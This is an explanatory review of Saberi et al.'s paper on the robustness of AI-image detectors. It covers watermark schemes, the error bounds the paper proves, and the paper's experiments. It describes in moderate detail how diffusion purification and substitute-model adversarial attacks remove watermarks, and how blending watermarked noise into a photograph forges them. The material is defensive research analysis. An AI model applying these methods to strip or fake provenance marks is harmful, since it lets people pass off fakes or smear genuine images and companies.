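# Saberi et al. on the Limits of AI-Image Detectors and Watermarks

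## What the paper studies and how AI images are detected

An AI-image detector is a program that estimates whether a picture came from a generative model. Platforms and newsrooms want detectors to catch faked events and impersonations, and companies that sell image generators want to recognize their own output. The two main designs are watermark detectors and classifier-based detectors. A watermark detector looks for a hidden signal that the generator's owner added when the image was made. Developers train a classifier-based detector on real images and on AI-made or manipulated ones, and it learns to tell them apart without a planted signal, using whatever traces the fakes contain.

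*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi et al., 2024) examines how well both designs work when someone deliberately alters the images. Its seven authors, Mehrdad Saberi, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, Keivan Rezaei, Aounon Kumar, Atoosa Chegini, Wenxiao Wang and Soheil Feizi, are computer scientists at the University of Maryland. They posted the paper in September 2023 and published it at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, where they presented it as a poster on May 8.

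### How a detector reads a watermark

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of a lighthouse. The company that runs the generator holds a key, a secret string of 32 bits (zeros and ones). Before the company delivers the picture, an encoder (a neural network) shifts many pixel values in a pattern that depends on the key. The shifts are too small for the user to notice. Later, someone finds a resized and compressed copy on a website and submits it to the company's detector. The detector extracts 32 bits from the pixels, and the score is the number that match the key. A clean copy might match on all 32, and compression might flip a few. A photograph that never went through the encoder should match on about 16, since each extracted bit has a 50% chance of matching the key.

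The company now needs a threshold, a score at which it will call an image watermarked. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, treat the choice as a statistical test. If the bits extracted from an unmarked image behave like fair coin flips, the number of matches M for a key of k bits follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that an unmarked image reaches the threshold τ is

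P(M ≥ τ) = 2⁻ᵏ × (the number of ways to match τ or more of the k bits).

For a 32-bit key and a threshold of 24 matches, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.35 percent. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) uses that threshold to keep the rate below 1 percent, which a threshold of 23 would narrowly fail to do. Fernandez and colleagues wanted a rate of one in a million, which required 41 matches with their 48-bit keys. Unlike the coin flips the formula assumes, the raw bits their extractor read from ordinary images were biased and correlated, so they had to correct the extractor's output before the formula applied.

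A classifier-based detector given the same lighthouse also compares a score with a threshold, but the score is based on how much the picture resembles the fakes in the training data, not on a key. The main advantage is that a classifier can examine images from a generator whose owner never added a watermark. However, classifiers are less accurate. The best such method that Fernandez and colleagues knew of in 2023 caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about one real image in a hundred. They pointed out that this would mean 10 million false flags a day on a platform that receives a billion images a day. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2026) showed that even state-of-the-art classifiers remain vulnerable under real-world conditions to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a model err.

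A watermark can also establish provenance, the record of where an image came from and how it was made or changed. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the watermark that Google has put on more than ten billion images and video frames, and they stress that even a perfect classifier would usually leave an image's exact origin unknown. But the absence of a watermark proves very little. A picture without the watermark may be a photograph, or it may come from a generator that adds a different watermark or none at all.

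### Two errors and one summary number

Saberi and colleagues use two error rates for watermark detectors. The evasion error is the share of watermarked images that the detector classifies as unmarked. The spoofing error is the share of unmarked images that it classifies as watermarked. Most other papers call the spoofing error the false positive rate and report the true positive rate, which is one minus the evasion error.

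A made-up example shows how reducing one error can increase the other. After heavy editing, five watermarked images score 31, 29, 26, 22 and 19 out of 32. Five unmarked images score 20, 17, 16, 15 and 13. With the threshold at 24, the detector misses two of the five watermarked images and flags none of the unmarked ones, so the evasion error is 40 percent and the spoofing error is zero. With the threshold at 18, the detector catches every watermarked image but also flags the unmarked image that scored 20, so the evasion error falls to zero and the spoofing error rises to 20 percent. No threshold brings both errors to zero, because one unmarked image scores higher than one of the watermarked images.

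Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the increase is smaller when the two groups of scores are far apart. *Where is the Watermark?* reports such a case. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, raising its method's threshold from 0.37 to 0.60 cut false positives from 6.2 to 0.5 percent and lowered the detection rate only from 100 to 99.8 percent. An attacker tries to bring the two groups close enough together that no threshold works well.

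AUROC measures that separation without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive image (here, a watermarked one) above a random negative one. The example has 25 pairs of a watermarked and an unmarked image, and the watermarked image scores higher in 24 of them, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, unmarked images tend to score higher than watermarked ones. An attacker who can push scores in a chosen direction can produce such values even when the detector otherwise works.

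However, a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a particular threshold. The made-up detector has an AUROC of 0.96 but misses 40 percent of watermarked images at the stricter threshold. Gowal and colleagues found AUROC too insensitive for practical use, because a service that checks images in bulk needs a spoofing error far below 1 percent, and AUROC averages over thresholds that no such service would choose. The paper's AUROC figures can therefore show that a detector has failed, when they are near 0.5, but even a figure of 0.95 doesn't establish that a detector is useful.

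### What a diffusion model does with noise

One of the watermarks in the paper and the main attack both depend on how diffusion models work, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion. In training, a computer adds random noise to a real picture, a little at a time, until only static is left. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in any of the noisy versions. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure static and removes the estimated noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt, until a clean image remains.

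A diffusion model can start from a finished picture instead of pure noise. In diffusion purification, an attacker adds a moderate amount of noise to a picture and has the model remove it. The new picture looks much like the old one because the broad shapes survive the noise, but the model has generated the finest detail anew. This can destroy a watermark stored in fine pixel detail.

The model's owner can also run the process in reverse, working back from an image to a good estimate of the noise that produced it. This is possible with a common version of the sampler that adds no fresh randomness along the way, so each starting noise leads to one particular image. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) uses this reversal to build a watermark.

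### Low and high perturbation budgets

Saberi and colleagues sort watermarks by perturbation budget, which is how far a watermark moves an image from its unmarked counterpart. They measured the distance pixel by pixel: take the difference at each pixel value, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. They also measured it in a latent space, meaning between the compressed descriptions of the two images that a neural network computes. These are the averages:

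| Watermark | Pixel distance | Latent distance | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 8.47 | low |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 6.67 | low |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 5.47 | low |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 13.84 | low |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 118.17 | high |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 52.81 | high |

The watermarks in the low group all make faint changes. Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) introduced RivaGAN for video in *Robust Invisible Video Watermarking with Attention*. It uses a trained encoder that may change each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. DwtDct and DwtDctSvd take an older approach, converting the image into frequencies, much as JPEG compression does, and adjusting some of the resulting numbers. WatermarkDM watermarks the images used to train a diffusion model, which then reproduces the signal in its own output. The experiments also include a seventh watermark,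 MBRS, which uses an encoder hardened against JPEG compression, but the distance table omits it.

StegaStamp began as a kind of invisible QR code. In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) trained an encoder to add a faint pattern carrying 100 bits to a picture, and a decoder to recover the bits from a photograph of a printout. Surviving a printer and a phone camera takes a stronger signal than surviving a resize. Even so, StegaStamp's pixel distance is less than a sixth of Tree-Ring's, and by that measure alone it is closer to the low group. The better reason for calling it high is its latent distance, which is the largest in the table. Watermarks can fall well between the low and high extremes, and StegaStamp's position in that range will matter for the attacks.

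Tree-Ring embeds its watermark before the image is generated. Wen and colleagues, who also worked at the University of Maryland, write a pattern of rings into the frequencies of the starting noise, which the diffusion model then turns into an image as usual. To check an image, the model's owner works back to an estimate of the starting noise and measures its distance from the key pattern. A small distance counts as a detection. Rings look the same after a rotation, so the watermark is more likely to survive if the image is rotated. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) explains that detectors cannot easily distinguish one Tree-Ring key from another, so a company can use only a few distinct keys.

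Several accounts of the paper took "high perturbation" to mean a watermark that people can see. Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* (2023) equated it with "actually visible" watermarks, and DailyAI's *AI image watermarks don’t work, and probably never will* (2023) described it as "adding a visible element to the image." *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*, an article on the University of Maryland's own website, called Google's SynthID imperceptible and then classed it as high perturbation. Tech Brew classed SynthID as low perturbation. The paper's table does not include SynthID.

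The distance measures how different the watermarked and unwatermarked pictures are, not how visible the watermark is. Tree-Ring shows this most clearly. If a diffusion model is given the same lighthouse prompt twice, once with ordinary starting noise and once with noise that contains the key, the second lighthouse may stand a little further left, under different clouds. Subtracting one picture from the other then gives a very large difference, which is why Tree-Ring's figure is 28 times RivaGAN's. But neither picture has a visible mark, and a viewer cannot tell which one contains the key. StegaStamp is a less clear example, because Tancik and colleagues said only that their code "approaches perceptual invisibility", but it does not add a visible logo either.

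Saberi and colleagues make four claims about these detectors:

1. Once an attacker applies diffusion purification to low-budget watermarks, evasion error and spoofing error trade off against each other, and with enough noise no detector can keep both small.
2. High-budget watermarks resist purification better, but an attacker can defeat them with a substitute model, a stand-in classifier that learns to imitate a detector the attacker cannot inspect.
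3. An attacker can also forge a watermark, by obtaining a watermarked image of pure noise and blending it into a real photograph.
4. For classifier-based detectors, the more random noise a detector can tolerate without changing its answer, the lower the ceiling on its AUROC, and the ceiling drops further as fake images come to resemble real ones.

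## Two proofs that noise limits detection

Saberi and colleagues use the same argument to prove their limits on watermarks and classifiers. If someone adds enough random noise to two slightly different groups of images, the groups overlap, and an image in the overlap could have come from either group. Both proofs use this overlap to derive formulas for how well any detector can do.

### Two measures of difference

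The proofs compare distributions, which describe how likely a source is to produce each possible image. Let R be the distribution of unmarked images and F the distribution of images watermarked with one particular key.

The Wasserstein distance W(R, F) is the least average distance the images in R must move to become the images in F. Each way of pairing the images in R with those in F gives an average pixel distance between paired images, and W is the smallest of these averages.

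Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that R and F assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no images in common).

Two groups of images can have a small Wasserstein distance but a large total variation. Suppose each image is a single pixel, the unmarked images have the values 10, 20 and 30, and a watermark adds 1 to each, giving 11, 21 and 31. The Wasserstein distance is only 1, because each value moves by 1. The total variation is also 1, but that is its maximum, reached because no value appears in both groups. A detector can tell the groups apart without error by checking whether the last digit is 1. Invisible watermarks similarly change images very little but leave a difference that the right detector can find.

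Total variation limits detection because "the detector calls this image watermarked" is itself an event. Under R its probability is the spoofing error e₁. Under F it is 1 − e₀, where e₀ is the evasion error. The gap between these two probabilities cannot exceed the total variation, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − TV(R, F).

A detector that ignores the image has a total error of 1. For example, if it calls everything watermarked, its evasion error is 0 and its spoofing error is 1. When the total variation is 1, as in the one-pixel example, the inequality allows a perfect detector. An attacker therefore wants to reduce it.

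### Why noise forces errors

Take one unmarked image and its watermarked counterpart, a distance d apart, and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Each image could now turn into many different noisy versions, and some noisy versions could have come from either image. The total variation between the two sets of noisy versions is

erf(d / (2√2σ)),

where erf, the Gauss error function, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. If d equals σ, the total variation is 0.38. It is 0.68 when d is twice σ and 0.95 when d is four times σ.

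The next step extends this from one pair to whole distributions. Pair the images in R and F in the best possible way, so that the average distance within a pair is W. The total variation between the noisy distributions cannot exceed the average of the pairs' total variations. And because the erf curve flattens as it rises, an average of erf values is never higher than erf of the average distance. Suppose, for instance, that half the pairs are identical and half are 2σ apart. The average of their total variations is 0.34, while the formula gives 0.38 for the average distance, σ. In general,

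TV(noisy R, noisy F) ≤ erf(W / (2√2σ)).

Aounon Kumar and Soheil Feizi, who co-wrote the paper, had already used this inequality in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022). There, they added noise to a model's inputs to guarantee that its accuracy would not drop much when the images changed slightly. Noise makes any model less sensitive to small differences between images, which helps when those differences are irrelevant but harms a watermark detector because it depends on them.

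A diffusion model adds noise in a slightly different way. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, shrink the image as they add noise:

noisy image = √ᾱ × image + √(1 − ᾱ) × random noise.

ᾱ is the share of the original signal's variance that survives, falling from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. Shrinking the signal multiplies every distance by √ᾱ, and the added noise has a standard deviation of √(1 − ᾱ). The formula for total variation includes both factors.

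The attacker then removes the noise. This can make the picture presentable again, but it cannot increase the total variation, because the denoiser's only input is the noisy image. Suppose some detector could separate the purified images better than any detector could separate the noisy ones. Running the denoiser and then that detector would itself be a way to detect noisy images, and it would outperform every detector for noisy images, which is a contradiction.

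Putting the steps together gives Theorem 1. After diffusion purification, every watermark detector satisfies

e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ W / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ))) ).

The theorem applies to every possible detector, including one that has the key and one retrained on purified images, whereas an experiment can only show that particular detectors fail. The proof also works for any denoiser. Saberi and colleagues point out that a better denoiser lets the attacker add more noise and still get a good picture, and that more noise raises the detector's minimum error.

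Theorem 1 places no limit on how much the attack damages the picture. An attacker who replaces the image with static achieves a total error of 1 but is left with an unusable image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) faced the same trade-off in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, when they introduced purification as a defence against adversarial examples and needed enough noise to remove the alterations without changing the content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, gave a partial guarantee of quality. They proved that if a denoiser can restore a noisy unmarked image, it can restore the watermarked version about as well, with a somewhat higher chance of failure.

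### What the theorem guarantees for real watermarks

The minimum error depends on W and on t, the fraction of the diffusion model's noising steps that the attacker applies. Saberi and colleagues plot the bound for one noise schedule taken from a practical diffusion model, but they do not work it out for the watermarks they measured. Assuming 1,000 steps, their schedule gives an ᾱ of about 0.68 at t = 0.2 and 0.475 at t = 0.3. Putting these values into the formula gives the following minimum total errors:

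| Wasserstein distance | t = 0.2 | t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 4.19 (RivaGAN's measured distance) | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The theorem seriously limits detection of a watermark with a distance of 1. At t = 0.2, even the best possible detector would misclassify about 23 percent of each group if its two error rates were equal. But for RivaGAN, which has the smallest pixel distance of the six watermarks in the paper's table, the theorem guarantees a total error of only 0.002 at the same setting. That bound would permit a nearly perfect detector, yet the AUROC of the detector that Saberi and colleagues tested fell to about 0.62.

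So the theorem alone does not explain why purification removed the watermarks at these settings. Saberi and colleagues call the bound "considerable, for real-world values of Wasserstein distance." That is true for distances of 1 or 2, but not for the distances they report. Their experiments show that existing detectors fail on purified images. A detector trained on such images might do better, and neither the experiments nor the theorem at these distances rules that out.

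The true guarantee may be stronger than the table suggests. The figure of 4.19 is the average distance between each image and its own watermarked copy. Another way of pairing the images could have a lower average, so 4.19 is an upper limit on W, the Wasserstein distance. Saberi and colleagues used it because the exact value takes a lot of computation. Tree-Ring's figure of 117.58 is also an upper limit, so it does not support their claim that the bound is vacuous for Tree-Ring because the Wasserstein distance is large.

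The pixel scale could make the guarantee much weaker. Saberi and colleagues do not state the scale of their distances. Zhao and colleagues measured image quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and for images of 256 by 256 pixels their results correspond to distances of about 4.2 for RivaGAN and 16.7 for StegaStamp. These are close to the 4.19 and 17.40 in Saberi and colleagues' table, which suggests that the table also uses 0 to 1. But Ho and colleagues scale pixels to the range −1 to 1 before adding noise, which doubles every distance. With RivaGAN's distance doubled to 8.38, the minimum total error at t = 0.3 falls from 0.05 to less than 0.0001.

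Adding the two errors together also hides something that matters to a company running a detector. At about the same time as Saberi and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues proved a similar theorem that gives the lowest possible evasion error for each spoofing error. For noise added directly to pixels, it is

e₀ ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − e₁) − Δ/s ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, Δ is the distance that the watermark moves an image, and s = √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) is the size of the noise relative to the surviving signal. When the two errors are equal, this gives the same total as Theorem 1. At very low spoofing errors it is much more demanding.

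A company might tolerate only one false alarm in a million, the rate that Fernandez and colleagues wanted. For a watermark that moves every image by 4.19, Zhao and colleagues' formula then implies that any detector must miss at least 78 percent of the purified watermarked images at t = 0.3, even though the minimum total error in the table is only 0.05. At t = 0.2, it must miss about 9 percent. If the pixel scale doubles the distance, the minimum at t = 0.3 drops to less than 0.1 percent. Whether the theory matters in practice for RivaGAN therefore depends heavily on the pixel scale, which the paper does not give.

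The theory fits the measurements better when the noise is larger relative to the watermark. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 500 photographs carrying the DwtDctSvd watermark, adding noise slightly larger than the distance the watermark had moved them. Their formula implies a total error of at least about 0.67 at that noise level, and the detector's measured error was higher.

### A ceiling for classifiers

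A classifier-based detector has no planted signal for an attacker to erase, so the second theorem starts from a property that a good classifier should have: small disturbances should not change its answer. The early layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the later layers use the features to decide whether the image is real or fake. Saberi and colleagues call a detector (σ, α)-robust if it repeats its original answer with a probability of at least 1 − α after someone adds noise of size σ to the features. This must hold for real and fake images alike, whichever answer the detector first gave. (This α is a tolerated rate of changed answers and has no connection with ᾱ.)

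Now let R and F be the distributions of real and fake images, and measure the Wasserstein distance W between their features. For Gaussian noise, write ψ = erf(W / (2√2σ)), the same expression that limited the total variation in Theorem 1. Theorem 2 states that a (σ, α)-robust detector satisfies

AUROC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2) / (1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²) / (2(1 − α)).

As before, adding noise to the features makes the distributions for real and fake images overlap, so their total variation is at most ψ. At any threshold, then, the share of fakes that the detector catches can exceed the share of real images that it wrongly flags by at most ψ. Its AUROC with noise is therefore at most ½ + ψ − ψ²/2. A robust detector gives nearly the same results with and without noise, so it cannot do much better on clean images than on noisy ones.

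With α = 0.01, the ceiling on AUROC is about 0.69 when W is half of σ, 0.83 when they are equal, and 0.97 when W is twice σ. When W is four times σ, the formula gives a number above 1, so it places no limit on AUROC.

Saberi and colleagues tested this trade-off between robustness and accuracy on FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 videos and versions of them with manipulated faces. They used faces altered with FaceSwap, a conventional computer-graphics method, and with DeepFakes, which relies on a trained model. They took five frames from each video, which gave them about 7,800 training images and 2,900 test images for each type of fake. No person appeared in both sets.

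Saberi et al. built detectors on two standard image-recognition networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and fixed the early layers so that the features stayed the same. They then trained the later layers on features with added noise, varying its standard deviation from 0 to 20. For each detector, they measured how much noise they could add before its classification stayed the same less than 99 percent of the time. Over five trials, training with more noise produced more robust detectors, and AUROC fell as robustness rose, for both networks and both types of fake.

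The result agrees with the direction the theorem predicts, but Saberi and colleagues did not estimate W for these features, so their plot of AUROC against robustness does not show how close the detectors came to the theoretical limit. Training with heavy noise can also make a classifier worse by hiding useful detail, even when the classifier is far from that limit.

### Where the classifier theorem is weak

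The noise in Theorem 2 affects a detector's internal features, while compression, resizing and deliberate attacks change pixels. Saberi and colleagues searched for pixel changes that would move the ResNet-18 features by a chosen amount and found that small changes to a picture of a face could move these features a long way. A detector's tolerance for feature noise is therefore weak evidence of how much visible damage to a picture it can withstand.

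A more technical problem is that the definition of robustness involves a single yes-or-no decision, but AUROC depends on every threshold, and the proof assumes that the detector is robust at all of them. A detector with a threshold so high that it calls every image real is perfectly robust, because noise never changes its answer. Yet its scores might still rank every fake above every real image, which would give it an AUROC of 1.

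A weaker limit still holds for a single decision. By the same reasoning, the share of fakes caught minus the share of real images wrongly flagged is at most (ψ + α)/(1 − α). With α = 0.01 and W equal to σ, the difference is at most 0.40, so a robust detector that catches 60 percent of the fakes must also flag at least 20 percent of the real images.

Both versions meaningfully limit detectors only if real and fake images are close together in the detector's features. Saberi and colleagues expect this as generators improve. But the distance depends on the features as well as the images, and a developer can look for features that separate the two groups. Two pictures that look equally real to a person may still have very different features. The theorem shows only that a detector cannot combine high accuracy with a tolerance for noise much larger than the gap between the groups. It doesn't show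 that detection must fail as fakes become more convincing.

Later papers measured how well classifiers perform on altered images. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real world Evaluation* (2025) tested 17 detectors and 10 vision-language models, which process both images and text, and reported limitations on images that had passed through several social media platforms or been digitized again. Deliberate attacks reduce performance more. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* reports that the strongest attack reduced the average AUROC of four leading detectors from 0.875 to about 0, and the AUROC of HIVE, a commercial detector, from 0.989 to 0.766.

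The same researchers also tried to defend one detector by rebuilding it with features trained to resist small, deliberate changes. Under the strongest attack, its AUROC rose from almost 0 to more than 0.7, but on clean images it fell from 0.914 to 0.844. A developer using this defence would therefore trade some accuracy on untouched images for resistance to altered ones. This resembles the trade-off in Theorem 2, but the theorem concerns random noise, so it does not directly predict the result.

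## Removing and forging watermarks: what the experiments found

Saberi and colleagues tested two ways of removing a watermark and one way of forging it, none of which requires access to the detector. The first removal attack, diffusion purification, requires only the watermarked image. The second, which uses a substitute model, requires thousands of example images with and without the watermark. Forgery requires a way to get an image watermarked.

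### Removing faint watermarks with noise

For the purification test, Saberi and colleagues took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and made a watermarked version of each. Tree-Ring cannot watermark an existing photograph, so they tested it on pictures generated from short captions. They purified the watermarked and unmarked images at three noise levels, then ran each watermark's detector on the results. The noise level, t, is again the fraction of the diffusion model's noising steps.

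The last two columns below compare the watermarked images before and after the attack at t = 0.2. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures pixel error in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of light and dark, and identical images score 1.

| Watermark | AUROC, t = 0.1 | AUROC, t = 0.2 | AUROC, t = 0.3 | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
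| RivaGAN | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 26.1 | 0.72 |
| DwtDct | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 26.0 | 0.72 |
| DwtDctSvd | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 26.1 | 0.72 |
| WatermarkDM | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 26.4 | 0.75 |
| MBRS | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 26.2 | 0.73 |
| StegaStamp | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 26.5 | 0.73 |
| Tree-Ring | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 28.3 | 0.86 |

At t = 0.2, the four low-budget watermarks scored between 0.54 and 0.64. With only 100 images in each group, the lowest of these scores are too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing. StegaStamp and Tree-Ring still scored 0.97 and 0.98. More noise lowered StegaStamp's score to 0.78, but Tree-Ring's only to 0.93.

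The gap between RivaGAN and StegaStamp makes sense when we compare how much the attack changes an image with how much each watermark does. Zhao and colleagues found that watermarking alone gave a PSNR of about 40.5 dB for RivaGAN and 28.5 dB for StegaStamp. Each 20 dB drop in PSNR means ten times the pixel error. Purification at t = 0.2 therefore changed RivaGAN's images roughly five times as much as the watermark had, but StegaStamp's only about 1.3 times as much.

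Purification mostly causes evasion errors. It lowered the scores of watermarked images but did not consistently raise those of unmarked ones, because an attacker without the key cannot add the right pattern to an image. Saberi and colleagues also tested whether the detector's owner could recover the signal by blurring or compressing the attacked images, or by purifying them again. At t = 0.2, none of these treatments raised the AUROC of any of the four low-budget watermarks.

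Saberi and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack removes these watermarks "by applying minimal changes to images." That is hard to accept at t = 0.2, where a PSNR of 26 dB means a typical pixel error of about 5 percent of the range from black to white, and an SSIM of 0.72 to 0.75 means that much of the fine texture has changed. The description fits better at t = 0.1, where PSNR was about 30 dB and RivaGAN, DwtDct and DwtDctSvd had already fallen to 0.66 or below, although WatermarkDM and MBRS had not. Zhao and colleagues likewise removed 98 percent of RivaGAN watermarks while keeping PSNR above 30 dB. Saberi and colleagues warn that at t = 0.3 the attack may alter images too much for some uses.

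How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to pass off an artist's picture as their own needs a close copy, but someone spreading a fake news photograph only needs it to look real. Both similarity scores penalize a regenerated patch of grass for having different blades, even if it looks natural.

### Imitating the detector

Purification left Tree-Ring almost intact, so Saberi and colleagues tried another attack. They trained an ordinary image classifier on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unmarked images, and it learned to tell them apart with more than 99.8 percent accuracy, without the key. They then calculated small pixel changes that would make this classifier give the wrong answer and applied them to new images. The real detector often misclassified the altered images too, even though it works quite differently.

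The attacker must know which of the training images carry the watermark. Saberi and colleagues suggest collecting watermarked images from the internet, which is plausible when a popular generator watermarks everything it makes. They trained their Tree-Ring classifier on images generated from simple captions, and the attack also worked on images generated from more varied captions taken from the web.

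Saberi and colleagues limited how much each pixel value could change on a scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of 2, Tree-Ring's AUROC fell to 0.14. StegaStamp withstood larger changes, with an AUROC of 1.00 at a limit of 4 and 0.92 at a limit of 8. It fell to chance level at a limit of 12, where they say the changes may be visible.

Tree-Ring's large pixel distance gave it little protection here, because that distance doesn't measure how hard it is to disturb the ring pattern the detector checks for.

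An AUROC of 0.14 is worse than guessing because this attack changes scores in both directions. Saberi and colleagues used the substitute model to estimate what makes an image look watermarked, then lowered the scores of watermarked images and raised those of unmarked ones. The figure therefore combines removal with forgery, and altering only watermarked images would not reverse the ranking so completely.

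The detector's owner can partly counter the attack by purifying images before checking them. Purification was originally used this way, and Tree-Ring's watermark survives it. With a pixel limit of 4, purifying the attacked images raised Tree-Ring's AUROC from 0.04 to 0.89. With a limit of 8, it recovered only to 0.53. Saberi and colleagues give no figure for the limit of 2, but a smaller change should be easier to remove, so their most striking result probably holds only if the owner does not purify images. For StegaStamp, purification made detection worse at small limits. At 4, it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.88, because it damages that watermark too.

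These results put Saberi and colleagues at odds with Zhao and colleagues, who removed more than 99 percent of three pixel-level watermarks by regenerating the images. Zhao and colleagues found that only heavy noise removed StegaStamp and that Tree-Ring resisted removal. They concluded that developers should move towards watermarks like Tree-Ring, which change what the picture shows while keeping its general meaning, though they called this "not a perfect solution." Both groups' measurements can be right, since Zhao and colleagues did not train a classifier on examples of the watermark. High-budget watermarks are safer against someone who has a single image and a diffusion model, but may not be against someone who has collected thousands of examples.

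A stronger watermark can also visibly degrade the image. Zhao and colleagues noticed blurring in StegaStamp images. Gowal and colleagues later asked people to look for flaws in the output of several watermarking methods, and StegaStamp produced the most.

### Forging a watermark

The third attack makes a detector find a watermark in a picture that the generator never made. Saberi and colleagues had each method watermark an image of random noise, then blended that image into an ordinary photograph. The blended photograph carried the watermark, and the detector often identified it as watermarked. For Tree-Ring, they instead had the generator produce a noisy picture with the key already in it.

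This works when the detector responds to a pattern without checking whether it belongs to the image. The attacker does not need to know the key or how the watermark works. Saberi and colleagues worry mainly about someone forging a company's watermark on obscene images to damage its reputation. The same method could make a photograph of a real event look AI-made.

This attack made every tested watermark less reliable. RivaGAN resisted it best, but some forged RivaGAN images passed as watermarked even at thresholds strict enough to keep false alarms rare. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of AUROC values. It also gives no similarity scores for the forged photographs, so it is harder to judge how good they look than how much purification degrades an image.

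Later attacks required even less. In *Robust Watermarks Leak*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed and forged watermarks using a single watermarked image, with no access to the encoder or the detector.

### How Google designed SynthID against such attacks

The 2023 scores are for academic watermarks and don't include SynthID. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues published an account of SynthID's security that lists regeneration, substitute models and forgery among the threats. Several of their defences correspond closely to the attacks above.

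Most of these defences address forgery. The main one ties the watermark to the image's content. During training, Gowal and colleagues penalized the encoder if a watermark extracted from one image would work on another, which the blended-noise forgery relies on. They also suggest not watermarking nearly uniform images, which have little content to tie the watermark to. Random noise is far from uniform, so a filter would also have to look for noise to stop Saberi and colleagues' forgery.

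A third defence against forgery is for the company to store a fingerprint, a short numerical description, of every image it generates. To count as the company's own, an image must carry the right watermark and closely match a stored fingerprint. A photograph with a forged watermark would fail the second check. However, storage costs money, and the chance of an accidental match rises as the database grows, so Gowal and colleagues expect a company to keep fingerprints only for a limited time.

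Gowal and colleagues recommend defending against substitute models by varying the watermarks enough that an attacker's classifier has trouble learning them. Tying the watermark to the image's content may also help. Saberi and colleagues found that the pixel changes needed to defeat a given watermark looked much the same from one image to the next. If the watermark differs with every image, attackers should have less of a common pattern to exploit. Gowal and colleagues also discuss training the detector on adversarial examples, but say that this either reduces performance or requires a more visible watermark.

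Their claims about purification are the most limited. They trained the system on many kinds of alteration and made sure it withstood "weak" regeneration by readily available models, such as networks that compress and rebuild a picture. They do not claim that it withstands strong diffusion purification.

Gowal and colleagues write that "achieving perfect security is impossible," and say they aim to make attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. Limiting how often outsiders may query the detector makes attacks by trial and error harder, but it would not have affected Saberi and colleagues, who never needed to query it. Google can also replace its detector at any time, but this helps only in part because pictures already in circulation keep their original watermarks.

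In their published tests, a version of SynthID for outside partners detected 99.98 percent of watermarked images, averaged over 30 kinds of ordinary edits such as cropping, compression and colour filters, with a spoofing error of 0.1 percent. StegaStamp detected about 72 percent. These tests measured how well SynthID survives normal use, but not how well it resists any of the three attacks.

### Newer watermarks and the traces of removal

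Some recent academic watermarks survive the purification that defeated older ones. In *WaveMark*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Zhao and colleagues' attack to seven watermarks, using 100 images for each, and measured the percentage of hidden bits the detector still read correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent. Four of the seven, including their own WaveMark, kept an accuracy of at least 98 percent. Stable Signature, the 2023 watermark by Fernandez and colleagues, fell to 48.5 percent.

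Newer attacks were more effective. One treats the picture as the first frame of a video and predicts the next. It brought six of the seven watermarks down to between 48 and 55 percent, but the new frames differed substantially from the original pictures. Another attack, which works on a compressed description of the image, left WaveMark at 89 percent and the others at 62 percent or below. Cao and several of the same colleagues had also developed that attack, and they ran it as originally configured, so an attacker who tailored it to WaveMark might do better.

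Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, asked whether neural networks had made watermarks harder to remove. They compared two recent neural methods, VideoSeal and TrustMark, with a method from 2008, all adjusted to change the picture by the same amount. Diffusion purification worked equally well on all three, but only by lowering PSNR to 30 dB or less. When attackers could query the detector, they had to change the 2008 method's images over five times as much as the neural methods' images to succeed every time.

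A picture with a low PSNR can still look good. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that the winner of a watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS 2024 used regeneration to remove several kinds of watermark while keeping the pictures visually convincing.

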